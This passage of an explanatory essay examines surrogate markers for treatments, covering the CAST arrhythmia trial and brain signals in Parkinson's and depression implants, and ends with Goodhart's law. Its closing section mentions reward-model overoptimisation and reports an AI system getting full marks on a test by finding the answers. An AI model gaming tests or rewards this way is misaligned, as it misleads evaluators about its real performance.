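If T is the outcome, S the marker and Z the treatment group, the last requirement is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). For a mood implant, on days when the device counts 300 threshold crossings, the patient's mood should on average be the same whether the current was on or off. A correlation between the signal and mood meets only the third requirement. Fleming and DeMets point out that the correlation is usually easy to check, but that it is much harder to show that a marker captures the full effect of treatment. In HIV trials, the count of CD4 immune cells predicted illness but did not capture the drugs' effect on it.

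Even when a marker correlates perfectly with an outcome, a treatment that improves the marker may not improve the outcome. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows this with two straight lines, one for each group in a trial. In an invented version for a mood implant, severity equals the signal in patients without stimulation and twice the signal in patients with it. If the average signal is 20 in the untreated group and 15 in the treated group, average severity is 20 in the untreated group and 30 in the treated group. The treated group's signal is 25% lower and its depression is 50% more severe, although the correlation within each group is exactly 1.

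The slope could double simply because stimulation lowers the signal without changing mood. If the current halves gamma power at every level of mood, a severity of 20 goes with a reading of 10 instead of 20. The patient still has higher readings on her worse days, so a team that rechecked the correlation after switching on the current would find it as strong as before, even though the stimulation had not improved her mood.

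Comparing her mood at equal readings, with the current on and off, would reveal this. The UCSF trial's six-week periods without stimulation could supply some of the data. But the comparison has a weakness, because sorting patients by a marker's value is not the same as controlling that value by experiment, a distinction that *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes in general terms. A day with 300 detections during treatment might have had 500 without it, so it may differ in sleep or stress from an untreated day with 300, and those differences could also affect mood.

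Few markers fully pass Prentice's test, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A marker that falls short can still help identify promising treatments. Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates this way before a larger trial measures what matters to patients. A treatment may also help in a way the marker doesn't measure, so a patient may have benefited even if the signal is disappointing.

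### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a marker that correlates with better outcomes and still make patients worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even when improving the marker helps patients. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, studied when the paradox can occur despite a strong correlation between marker and outcome. At least one of three things must be true. The treatment may cause harm by a route that does not involve the marker. Something else may influence both the marker and the outcome, so that their correlation is misleading about the effect of changing the marker. Or the treatment may improve the marker in different people from those whose outcome depends on it.

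An implant could improve the marker while directly harming the patient. Stimulation might lower gamma and improve mood a little but also disturb sleep, as evening bursts did in the UCSF patient. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes, in a discussion of survival, that patients may gain nothing from a better marker if the treatment's toxicity grows in step with its benefit. More bursts could likewise lower the signal but worsen sleep enough that the patient is no better off overall.

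People can also respond to the same stimulation in opposite ways. Fleeting and colleagues describe preliminary results in which stimulating sites connected to a brain circuit involved in depression improved depression in severely depressed patients but brought it on in patients who had none. An average across the two groups could hide both effects.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known example comes from cardiology. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. According to Fleming and DeMets, ventricular arrhythmia is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications, particularly sudden death. Sudden death often happens when the ventricles lose their rhythm altogether, so it was reasonable to think the extra beats were an early step towards it.

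Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. US regulators approved them for people whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had yet checked whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the registry entry. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to find one that cut extra beats by at least 80% or short runs of rapid beats by 90%. By 30 March 1989 they had found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Those patients were then randomly assigned to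 that drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors were told which.

This design favoured the drugs, because everyone in the comparison had already shown the desired change in the marker. Even so, the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking either drug, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). There were 33 deaths from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrests with the drugs and 9 with placebo.

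The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* summarises, included a few more patients and deaths.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated over ten months. The investigators kept testing moricizine against placebo until August 1991, when they stopped that test early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

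The final report did not explain the mechanism. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, later proposed that the drugs became dangerous when part of the heart ran short of blood (ischaemia). They added together sudden deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and new or worsening chest pain. The totals were almost identical, 131 with the drugs and 129 with placebo, but 55 of the events with the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 with placebo. The drugs seemed to make these events more deadly without making them more common.

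Their analysis came after the trial and assumed that ischaemia caused the non-fatal events, but animal experiments support the analysis. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that flecainide provoked dangerous rhythms in dogs during acute ischaemia at concentrations about 20 times lower than in dogs with older, healed damage. The lower concentrations were within the range that doctors use in patients. The drugs could therefore suppress extra beats under ordinary conditions and still make a fatal rhythm more likely when the heart's blood supply failed.

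The excess deaths also make it impossible to tell from CAST whether suppressing extra beats did any good. A later trial in heart failure avoided this problem because its drug, amiodarone, did not increase deaths. Amiodarone suppressed ventricular arrhythmias and improved the heart's pumping, but it did not make patients live longer overall. Damaged heart muscle may cause both the extra beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would not remove the danger.

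CAST's results apply to particular drugs in particular patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended them too far, from people who had recently had heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions. Harm should also be easier to notice with mood implants than it was in CAST. The trial's patients had almost no symptoms, so neither they nor their doctors could notice that treatment was making them worse until someone died. A depressed patient can say how she feels the same day, and the UCSF team chose where to stimulate by asking its patient about her symptoms rather than relying on a drop in gamma power. CAST is a closer parallel for effects that a patient cannot report so quickly, such as a lasting change in her relationships or judgment.

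### Markers that have held up

Blood pressure has a much better record as a marker. Fleming and DeMets cite a large trial in which a stepped treatment programme, starting with diuretics, reduced total mortality by 17% in people with mildly raised pressure. A second trial confirmed that low-dose diuretics reduced strokes and heart attacks and improved survival in older people.

In 1996, there was still reason to doubt that a newer drug helped patients just because it lowered their blood pressure. Calcium channel blockers lowered it well, but no completed trial had shown that they prevented heart attacks or deaths in people with high blood pressure, and one observational study suggested that they might cause heart attacks. In 2002, the ALLHAT trial, which compared several blood pressure drugs in tens of thousands of patients, largely removed that worry. Patients taking the calcium channel blocker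 amlodipine had about as many heart attacks and deaths as those taking a diuretic, although more of them developed heart failure.

Blood pressure is a good surrogate for two reasons. High pressure itself damages the heart and arteries, so it contributes to the outcome. Drugs that lower it in different ways also prevent many of the same events, which suggests that the benefit comes from lowering the pressure. A mood signal would similarly be more credible if medication, ECT and stimulation at several sites all lowered it in the patients who recovered and not in the others. That would be good evidence that the signal tracks recovery, though it could still be a by-product rather than a cause.

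In trials, whether lower cholesterol meant a longer life depended on how the treatment lowered it. Fleming and DeMets describe a pooled analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and older drugs. These treatments cut cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, so total mortality was 1% higher. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin reduced cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* describes hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin, which also lowers cholesterol but increased heart disease in a randomised trial. Likewise, evidence that gamma power is a good guide under VC/VS stimulation would not automatically carry over to a device that stimulates somewhere else.

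### Beta activity in Parkinson's disease

The closest test of these ideas in the brain comes from Parkinson's disease, which makes movement slow and stiff and often causes tremor. Patients tend to have unusually strong beta activity in the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that help control movement. One of these, the subthalamic nucleus, is a common target for DBS. Both DBS and levodopa, the standard drug, reduce beta activity. Slowness and stiffness tend to ease as it falls, but tremor follows it less closely.

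Researchers have also tried to impose the rhythm. In *Excessive synchronization of basal ganglia neurons at 20 Hz slows movement in Parkinson's disease* (2007), Chiung-Chu Chen and colleagues stimulated the subthalamic nucleus 20 times a second, within the beta range, and patients tapped their fingers more slowly. This suggests that beta activity contributes to slow movement, although the effect was small and the pulses may have had effects other than strengthening the beta rhythm.

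Adaptive DBS, the usual name for closed-loop stimulation in Parkinson's disease, turns the current up when beta activity is high and down when it is low. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* describes an early study of eight patients in which the assessors were blinded. Movement scores improved by about 50% compared with no treatment and were about 27% better than with continuous stimulation, while the current was on for 56% less time. In a double-blind comparison over eight hours, adaptive stimulation again produced better movement scores and used about 43% less energy. A randomised trial of long-term use also had encouraging results for movement and quality of life, but it included only four patients, and the devices tracked either beta or gamma activity.

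These results support using beta activity to decide when to stimulate, but they are weaker evidence that suppressing it is what helps. If beta suppression were all that mattered, continuous stimulation should have done at least as well, because it is always on. It did worse, which suggests that the extra current had harmful effects that a beta reading would not show. Most of these trials were small and short, but the approach has reached ordinary care. US regulators approved an adaptive system from Medtronic for Parkinson's disease in February 2025.

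Walking is the clearest case of a mismatch between the marker and what the patient needs. Fleeting and colleagues report that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus reliably improves tremor, stiffness and slowness, but that up to a third of patients have freezing of gait that persists or first appears after surgery. Their feet suddenly seem stuck to the floor, and falls are common. Because this figure comes from DBS patients in general, not from a trial that suppressed beta activity and then counted freezing episodes, it is not direct evidence against the marker. It does show that the symptoms beta activity follows best can improve while a person still cannot walk safely. Recordings also link freezing to low-beta and high-beta activity in different parts of the nucleus, which a device that reduces all this activity to one number cannot distinguish.

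Several teams have responded by giving the device information about walking. Fleeting and colleagues describe work by Doris Wang's team at UCSF, whose device detects each leg's swing and changes the current in time with it. In five patients it made walking more even, and in a double-blind crossover trial it reduced falls compared with continuous stimulation, without worsening movement overall. Eduardo Moraud's team in Lausanne tested a device that uses activity in the subthalamic nucleus to recognise whether a person is sitting, standing or walking. In a proof-of-concept study of three people in everyday settings, both walking and the other main symptoms improved.

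The Lausanne device responds to power in frequency bands chosen for each patient, such as alpha or gamma. When that power rises because the patient has started to walk, the device lowers the current to a setting that suits walking. A controller that treated every rise as a symptom would raise the current instead.

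## What happened when mood implants changed the signal

Researchers can check whether a signal still reflects mood during treatment by changing the stimulation and measuring both the signal and the patient's symptoms. If she feels better only when the signal improves, the signal probably reflects her mood. If the signal improves but she feels the same, it probably reflects the electrical current. The depression studies that have measured both are small, and most used continuous stimulation, which did not adjust to the signal.

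### Five test stimulations at UCSF

Scangos and colleagues had both brain recordings and symptom ratings for only five of the UCSF patient's test stimulations. Gamma power in the amygdala fell in the two trials in which her symptoms improved and in none of the other three. The team concluded that lowering amygdala gamma may be necessary for improvement.

This is weak evidence. If gamma had fallen in two of the five trials for reasons unrelated to her mood, there would still have been a one in ten chance that those were the two trials that brought relief, because there are ten ways to pick two trials out of five.

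The three unsuccessful trials differed from the successful ones in other ways. Some used different stimulation settings. In others, the patient had few symptoms to relieve, or the current mainly made her more energetic without making her less depressed. Gamma may have stayed level because of the different settings, or because it was already low when she felt well.

### A signal of recovery

Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, followed more patients for longer. They implanted electrodes in the subcallosal cingulate, the region that BROADEN targeted, in ten people with treatment-resistant depression. The current ran continuously, and a psychiatrist adjusted it. The implants could also record brain activity, so the team could look for a signal of recovery, but that signal did not control the current.

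After 24 weeks of stimulation, the average score on the 17-item Hamilton scale had fallen from 22.3 to 7.3. Nine of the ten patients had responded and seven were in remission. Everyone received active stimulation, so hope or weekly attention may explain some or all of the improvement. Only six patients had usable recordings, because some of the data contained interference and the protocol changed after the first implantations.

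Each week the team recorded for 15 minutes, half with the current on and half with it off, and analysed only the half with it off because the current distorts the recording. They cut this half into ten-second segments and calculated 20 features for each. Twelve were the power in six frequency bands on each side of the brain. Six measured how closely activity on the two sides varied together in each band, and two measured how much the strength of fast activity depended on the timing of a slow rhythm.

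Five of the six patients recovered in the typical way. The researchers labelled these patients' first four weeks of stimulation "sick" and their last four "stable response", and trained a neural network to tell the two apart. When they trained it on four patients and tested it on the fifth, the average area under the curve was 0.87. A single decoder worked reasonably well across patients, whereas the UCSF team had to find a marker for one woman.

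A second model compressed the 20 features into a few numbers and forced one of them to carry the information the network was using. The signal is that number, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A high value means the recording resembles those from the sick weeks.

The team then followed the signal through the months in between. In more than 90% of weeks, it put patients in the same state as their Hamilton scores did. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers counted a patient as sick until the start of a lasting response and as recovered from then on, so each of the five changed state only once. A rule that labeled every patient sick before week 12 and recovered from week 12 on would be right in 22 of 24 weeks for someone who recovered in week 10 or week 14. Any brain measure that drifted steadily after surgery, perhaps because tissue was healing around the electrodes,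 could do about as well.

The sixth patient was a better test because this person got worse, starting the stimulation phase in remission and relapsing after about four months. The team had left this patient's recordings out of training, but the signal still moved from well to sick, which it would not have done if it only tracked the passage of time. It agreed with the Hamilton scores in 75% of weeks (P = 0.029). It also crossed the threshold for illness in week 12, five weeks before the scores showed a relapse. The 75% figure counts those five weeks as errors, although a doctor might value the early warning more than the agreement.

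The timing of recovery gives some further support. Patients whose white matter was in worse condition before surgery took longer to recover, as measured by the signal, and the signal changed at about the same time as their facial expressions. These correlations come from a few people, and the researchers did not correct the white-matter results for the number of comparisons they made.

### Eight voltage increases

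The psychiatrist could raise the voltage in steps of half a volt, guided by the Hamilton score and clinical judgement. The team could analyse eight increases. In the week after an increase, the signal fell by an average of 0.18 on its 0-to-1 scale (P = 0.039), while the Hamilton score did not change significantly (P = 0.151). The change in the signal also differed from the change after randomly chosen weeks without an increase (P = 0.034).

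One explanation is that the signal shows recovery before the Hamilton depression score does. Subcallosal cingulate stimulation usually takes weeks to relieve depression, and the score also changes with poor sleep or a stressful week, so the brain might begin to recover before the score improves. The early warning of relapse fits this explanation. If it is right, the signal would help a doctor decide whether to raise the voltage or wait.

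The other possibility is that the signal reflects the stimulation itself. The implant recorded from the contacts on either side of the stimulating one, so it measured activity in tissue very close to the current. The team used recordings made when the current had been off for only a few minutes, and its effects on nearby neurons could last longer than that. The signal could then improve even if the patient was not going to get better.

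Either explanation fits the patient who relapsed. Each increase in voltage lowered the signal, but the improvement lasted only after the third. The first two increases may have been too small to restore a stable state, or the tissue may have reacted to each new voltage and then adjusted.

Eight voltage increases are too few to choose between these explanations. If raising the voltage lowered the Hamilton score by half a standard deviation of its usual weekly change, a test on eight increases would detect the drop only about a third of the time. So the lack of a significant change in the score is poor evidence that patients were not improving.

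The evidence that the signal changed is also weak. The P-value of 0.039 comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Alagapan and colleagues chose one-sided tests because their sample was too small for two-sided ones to reach the usual threshold. The eight increases came from at most six patients, so they were not independent. The result was significant for the signal and not for the score, but the team would have to compare the two changes directly to show that the signal responded more.

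Doctors also tend to raise the voltage when a patient is doing badly, and bad weeks are often followed by better ones whatever the doctor does. This could explain some of the fall in the signal. But the psychiatrist was looking at the Hamilton score, not the signal, so we would expect this effect to improve the score at least as much, and the score did not clearly improve.

A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning patients to a real or sham increase in voltage and following them for two or three months. Patients with the largest early falls in the signal should later have the largest falls in their depression scores if the signal changes ahead of recovery, but not if it only responds to the current.

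### An anxious patient with a good signal

In another patient, the signal indicated stable recovery well before the Hamilton score did. Individual items on the scale showed that rising anxiety had kept the total high while the core symptoms of depression had not changed, and the psychiatrist's notes confirmed this. Alagapan and colleagues consider this a strength of the signal, because it could stop a doctor from treating passing distress as a relapse.

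For a doctor who also talks to the patient, that seems right. An automatic device would have only the signal, which looked good, and might reduce stimulation for someone who was becoming more anxious. That would be a mistake only if more current would have eased the anxiety, which the trial did not test. Either way, the patient's week was worse than the signal indicated. The UCSF decoder might have handled this better, since its training labels combined depression with anxiety.

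The researchers treated the signal as correct in both of the main cases where it disagreed with the score. When the first patient's signal was bad but the score was good, they called the signal an early warning, and the patient did relapse. They concluded that anxiety had distorted the second patient's score, which was bad while the signal was good, and the psychiatrist had noted that patient's anxiety. But they gave both explanations after seeing the data. A fairer test would be to decide in advance which disagreements count as errors, and apply that rule to new patients.

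### Beta power that fell and then rose

One component of the signal fell and then rose during treatment. In the first four weeks of stimulation, power in the lower part of the beta band (13–20 hertz) on the left side of the brain was lower in all five typical patients than in the last week before stimulation. By weeks 21 to 24, it was above that pre-stimulation level in all five. Each comparison has a P-value of 0.031, the lowest a one-sided test of this kind can give with five people.

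Researchers had earlier seen the same initial drop when surgeons briefly stimulated this region in the operating room. Alagapan and colleagues suggest that the drop reflects the brain's release from a fixed depressive state, and that the later rise reflects a new, healthier state. They compare this pattern to the effect of some antidepressants, which suppress serotonin-producing neurons at first but let them recover over about two weeks. The recordings are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

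A controller trained only on the early change could adjust beta power in the wrong direction. During the first month, beta power was low while the five patients' average Hamilton score fell from 18.8 to 15.2. From those weeks alone, a developer might reasonably conclude that lower beta was better and build a device to keep it low. By the sixth month, when the average score was about 7, that device would suppress the high beta power of recovered patients. This is an inference from the recordings. The trial did not include such a controller, so it does not show what suppressing beta at that stage would do to a patient.

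The same risk might apply to the UCSF method, in which researchers search for a marker over ten days and favour one that falls when stimulation brings quick relief. But the UCSF team used a different rhythm, gamma, in a different region, and gamma power still tracked their patient's mood months later, though daily treatment had not yet begun.

### Theta activity in the Shanghai trial

The Shanghai study had an advantage over both American studies because it compared the signal after active and sham stimulation in the same patients. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 26 people who first received open-label stimulation of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST) and the nucleus accumbens for at least six months. At the last follow-up, on average 19 months after the start, 13 had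 responded, nine of them in remission. Patients then had two weeks of active stimulation and two weeks of sham, in random order.

In nine patients with enough recordings, theta power in the BNST was lower after active stimulation than after sham (P = 0.04 after correction for testing several frequency bands). Theta power also had a correlation of 0.42 with Hamilton scores during this phase. These results suggest that both the signal and the symptoms responded to treatment.

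The match was weaker from moment to moment. Across 110 recordings, theta had a correlation of 0.24 with how anxious patients said they felt at the time and no significant correlation with their mood. In the University of Cambridge's *Deep brain stimulation successful for one in two patients*, Valerie Voon, one of the study's senior researchers, proposes a device that would turn the current up when theta is high and down when it is low. Such a device would respond mainly to anxiety, and only roughly. Theta accounts for only about 6% of the variation in anxiety, so the device would often deliver more current to people who felt calm.

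The press release also says the reduction in theta matched the improvement in symptoms. Wang and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that theta and Hamilton scores diverged after active or long-term stimulation and suggesting that recording problems may be the cause. This divergence matters more than the overall correlation because a closed-loop device would have to rely on theta in patients already receiving stimulation.

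In some patients who had active stimulation first, theta stayed low during the sham weeks. The effects of stimulation may have persisted, since the team left only two days between the active and sham periods. Low theta matched these patients' mood if they stayed well during those weeks, but not if they became depressed again while it was still low.

Theta also predicted improvement in this trial, which is easy to confuse with tracking symptoms. Patients with lower theta in the days after surgery improved more over the next three months, and theta alone accounted for 55% of the variation in how far their Hamilton scores fell. But in those first days, patients with higher theta were not more depressed than the others. A measure that helps doctors choose patients for surgery isn't necessarily one that a device should try to lower.

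Low theta is also not a good sign everywhere in the brain. In *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control*, researchers measured prefrontal theta while patients did a task with conflicting cues, with stimulation on and off. Among eight patients, those whose theta rose most with stimulation tended to have the largest improvements in depression, with a correlation of 0.76. A controller that suppressed prefrontal theta would counteract the change that accompanied improvement.

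*Deep Brain Stimulation Induces Antidepressant Effects by Restoring High‐Fidelity Communication* tracks five people over two years, with electrodes in the BNST and nucleus accumbens. Six measures of brain activity together agreed closely with their depression scores. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because with six measures and only five people, a statistical model can fit well by chance, and slow changes in brain activity and mood could coincide without being connected.

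### Results against sham stimulation

A signal can follow the benefit of stimulation only if there is a benefit, and the two largest sham-controlled trials of continuous stimulation found no significant one. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, by Krystal, Chang and colleagues, gives the response rates. In RECLAIM, with 29 patients, 20% responded to active stimulation and 14% to sham, a difference of one person. In BROADEN, with 90 patients, the rates were 20% and 17%, and the trial stopped halfway after an interim analysis suggested it was unlikely to succeed.

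These rates are far below the 90% that Alagapan and colleagues reported for the region BROADEN had targeted. Better placement may explain part of the gap. Surgeons now trace the fibre tracts in each patient's brain before choosing where to put the electrodes, and Fleeting and colleagues report that this has raised long-term response rates in the region from about 50% to about 80%. But those patients knew they were being treated, so the rates do not measure how much better the method would do than sham stimulation.

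Recording brain activity during a sham-controlled trial would also help show what a signal measures. Some patients improve on sham stimulation, which delivers no current, so if their signal falls too, it must be tracking their mood or something closely tied to it. If the signal falls in patients who receive active stimulation but stay depressed, it is responding to the current. The recovery signal has barely been tested in this second way, because nine of the ten patients responded to treatment. Half of the Shanghai patients did not, so that team could check whether theta also fell in those for whom it has recordings.

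The Shanghai trial may also provide better evidence that stimulation works. The abstract of its preprint, *Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis-Nucleus Accumbens Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression*, gives a large difference of 9.8 points in favour of active stimulation over sham (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 13.5), apparently on the Hamilton scale. The average score had fallen by 10.1 points over the whole open-label phase, so most of the benefit seems to have disappeared within two weeks after stimulation stopped.

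In November 2025, Wang and colleagues said they had submitted these results elsewhere, and the University of Cambridge expected publication "shortly", so there is reason to wait for the full report. Another reason for caution is that the patients could tell which setting they were on, despite the blinding. Someone who has been well for months and realises that the device is off may become anxious and low for that reason alone. That would increase the difference between the two periods without showing that the current itself relieves depression.

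In an earlier randomised, double-blind crossover trial, Fitzgerald, Hoy and colleagues stimulated the same target, the BNST, in eight patients and got a different result, reported in *No Consistent Antidepressant Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024). The Shanghai researchers think the trial failed because it was small and used fixed settings instead of adjusting them for each person. Both reasons are plausible, but resolving the disagreement will require a larger trial of individually adjusted stimulation with secure blinding.

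The Zhejiang team has reported higher rates for DeepAxtiv, its closed-loop device. According to Inside BCI, the first effects appeared within one to eight weeks, and all six patients eventually responded, with five reaching remission. The team compares this with an international average response rate of about 54%. If each patient had a 54% chance of responding, all six would respond only about 2.5% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

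But the trial had no control group, and the team had not published a paper or disclosed which rating scale it used. The high response rate also does not show that reading the brain helped, since nine of ten patients in Alagapan's study responded to continuous stimulation. The most informative result comes from a 30-year-old woman who had been depressed for about eight years. Her symptoms changed markedly when doctors switched the current off and eased when they switched it back on. This suggests that she depended on the stimulation, although she may have known when it was off. The reported results cover only symptoms, so we don't know whether the device's own indicators changed with them.

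### A sham biomarker as the control

Most sham-controlled trials compare stimulation with no stimulation, which cannot show whether reading the brain makes a closed-loop device more effective. The sham-biomarker periods in the UCSF trial can show this, because the patient still receives stimulation at the site the team chose for her, but its timing no longer depends on her mood signal.

| Result on the depression scales | What it would suggest |
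|---|---|
| The real biomarker does better than the sham biomarker and no stimulation | Stimulating when the signal appears adds to the benefit |
| Both biomarkers do equally well, and better than no stimulation | The site and the amount of current matter, and reading the signal adds little |
| All three do equally well | The current adds nothing measurable, or its effects last into the next period |
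| The sham biomarker does better than the real one | The signal picks poor moments to stimulate |

The gamma counts from each period would be as useful as the ratings. If the count fell during real-biomarker stimulation but the patient's ratings were no better than with the current off, the device would have lowered the signal without improving her mood. If her ratings improved equally with both biomarkers but gamma fell only with the real one, that would suggest she didn't need lower gamma to feel better.

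The comparison between real and sham triggers is fair only if patients receive about the same number of bursts in both. The two conditions may also differ less than they appear to. Scangos and colleagues recorded an average of 468 detections a day in their first patient and capped daily treatment at 300 bursts, or half an hour of current. At that rate she would reach the cap on most days. She would then receive the same dose on a bad day with 600 detections as on a better day with 350, and the signal would mainly affect what time of day she received it. A sham trigger that spread 300 bursts across the day might give her almost the same treatment.

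The design has an advantage over the Shanghai trial, because the first UCSF patient could not feel six-second bursts at 1 milliampere. If the other patients cannot feel them either, they will find it harder to guess which condition they are in. Carryover could still be a problem, since six weeks may be too short for the effects of months of treatment to fade.

The trial planned to enroll 12 patients, so it could detect a large difference between the real and sham biomarkers but could easily miss a modest one. The copy of the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists no results. Krystal and colleagues show six participants in their slides. They claim preliminary evidence that closed-loop stimulation may be a viable treatment, but they do not report how the sham biomarker compared with the real one.

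## How optimising a proxy breaks its link to the goal

Charles Goodhart first stated his law in the 1970s as an adviser at the Bank of England, when central banks hoped to steer the economy through measures of money that had moved predictably with it. When officials restricted one kind of money, banks could devise new financial assets that the restriction did not cover. Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

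The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, she wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it separates strong students from weak ones.

Goodhart's own version fits mood implants better because it concerns a relation between two quantities, such as gamma power and mood. But neither version is precise enough to predict how the relation will fail, how quickly, or whether anyone will be worse off.

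### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. They divide these effects into four kinds by what causes the collapse.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because an imperfect proxy measures the goal with some error, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a large error. A developer who generates a hundred chatbot answers and keeps the one with the best automatic score will tend to get a good answer whose score is also too high. A doctor who tries twenty stimulation settings and keeps the one with the lowest gamma reading will tend to choose a decent setting that she tested when gamma happened to be low for other reasons. The patient should do better than on an average setting, but not as well as the doctor would expect from the reading.

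Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training examples, a scoring program may learn to favour length without limit, and a chatbot trained to score well on it will ramble. They had seen this happen in other experiments. With an implant, suppose stimulation pushed gamma power far below its level on the patient's best days. She might feel calmer still, or flat or drowsy, and the team would have no earlier recordings at that level to help them predict which.

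Causal Goodhart occurs when the intervention itself changes how the proxy and the goal are related. Length is again a good example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length goes with quality, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of this, and all three could affect an implant:

- The current could suppress gamma directly and leave mood alone, much as a teacher can raise grades by altering them.
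- It could act on a step between mood and gamma. If low mood raised gamma by spoiling the patient's sleep, a sleeping pill could lower gamma without lifting her mood.
- It could act on a shared cause, such as bad sleep. If she slept well every night, both gamma and mood would improve, but gamma would be a worse guide to her mood, because the nights that made the two move together would no longer vary.

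In the last case, the link between the signal and mood weakens while the patient gets better. A Goodhart effect means that the signal has become a less reliable measure of the goal, which can happen even when the outcome has not got worse.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has different aims and acts on its knowledge of the measure. For example, an AI system can get full marks on a test by finding the answers, as METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a mood implant, the agent would be the manufacturer, not the device. If regulators approved devices for reducing the number of gamma detections, a company could raise the detection threshold, which would lower the count without changing anyone's brain.

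### What noise alone would cost

Of the four, only the regressional effect allows a simple calculation. In the UCSF patient, amygdala gamma power and self-rated depression had an r² of 0.79, so the correlation r was about 0.89. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, with the signs set so that higher is better. If the relation is a straight line, the best prediction of her mood is

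predicted mood = r × signal.

When the signal is two standard deviations better than average, her predicted mood is 0.89 × 2, or about 1.8, standard deviations better than average. Noise accounts for the difference of 0.2, roughly a tenth of the apparent improvement. Her mood will vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.79), or 0.46, so on about two-thirds of such occasions it would be between 1.3 and 2.2 standard deviations better than average.

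Gao and colleagues give the same result in a different form. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, both normally distributed and both averaging zero. When the proxy equals x, the expected value of the goal is

x × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)).

The fraction is r². If a signal in the same units as mood reads 10 points above average, we should expect about 7.9 points of real improvement and 2.1 points of noise. (The fraction is r² in raw points but r in standard deviations, because noise makes the proxy more spread out than the goal.) Under these assumptions, raising the proxy always raises the goal on average, though by less than the proxy suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to lower our expectations by the right amount.

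The loss is small only if the signal tracks the symptom closely. The r² of 0.79 comes from 16 ratings. Even if we treat them as independent, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.96, so a reading two standard deviations better than average would predict an improvement of between 1.4 and 1.9 standard deviations. The count of threshold crossings, which the device actually used, had an r² of 0.59 and predicts an improvement of about 1.5. The theta signal in the Shanghai trial had a correlation of only 0.24 with momentary anxiety, so the same reading predicts an improvement of about 0.5, and three-quarters of the apparent gain would be noise.

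The calculation also assumes that the straight line extends to the reading in question and that stimulation does not change it. Both assumptions are doubtful. In 16 ratings drawn from a normal distribution, we would expect fewer than one to be two standard deviations better than average, so even this modest example is at the edge of the data. If half of the improvement in the signal came from current suppressing gamma directly, the predicted improvement in mood would be 0.9, not 1.8. If all of it did, her mood would not improve. With a signal that tracks mood as well as gamma power does, these extremal and causal errors could reduce the patient's benefit far more than noise.

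### Reward models

AI developers have studied proxy failure in much more detail than implant researchers, because they can push a proxy as hard as they like without hurting anyone. Their usual proxy for a good chatbot answer is a reward model, which resembles a mood decoder. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers train a language model to give the chosen answers higher scores. The trained model can score far more answers than people have time to read. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

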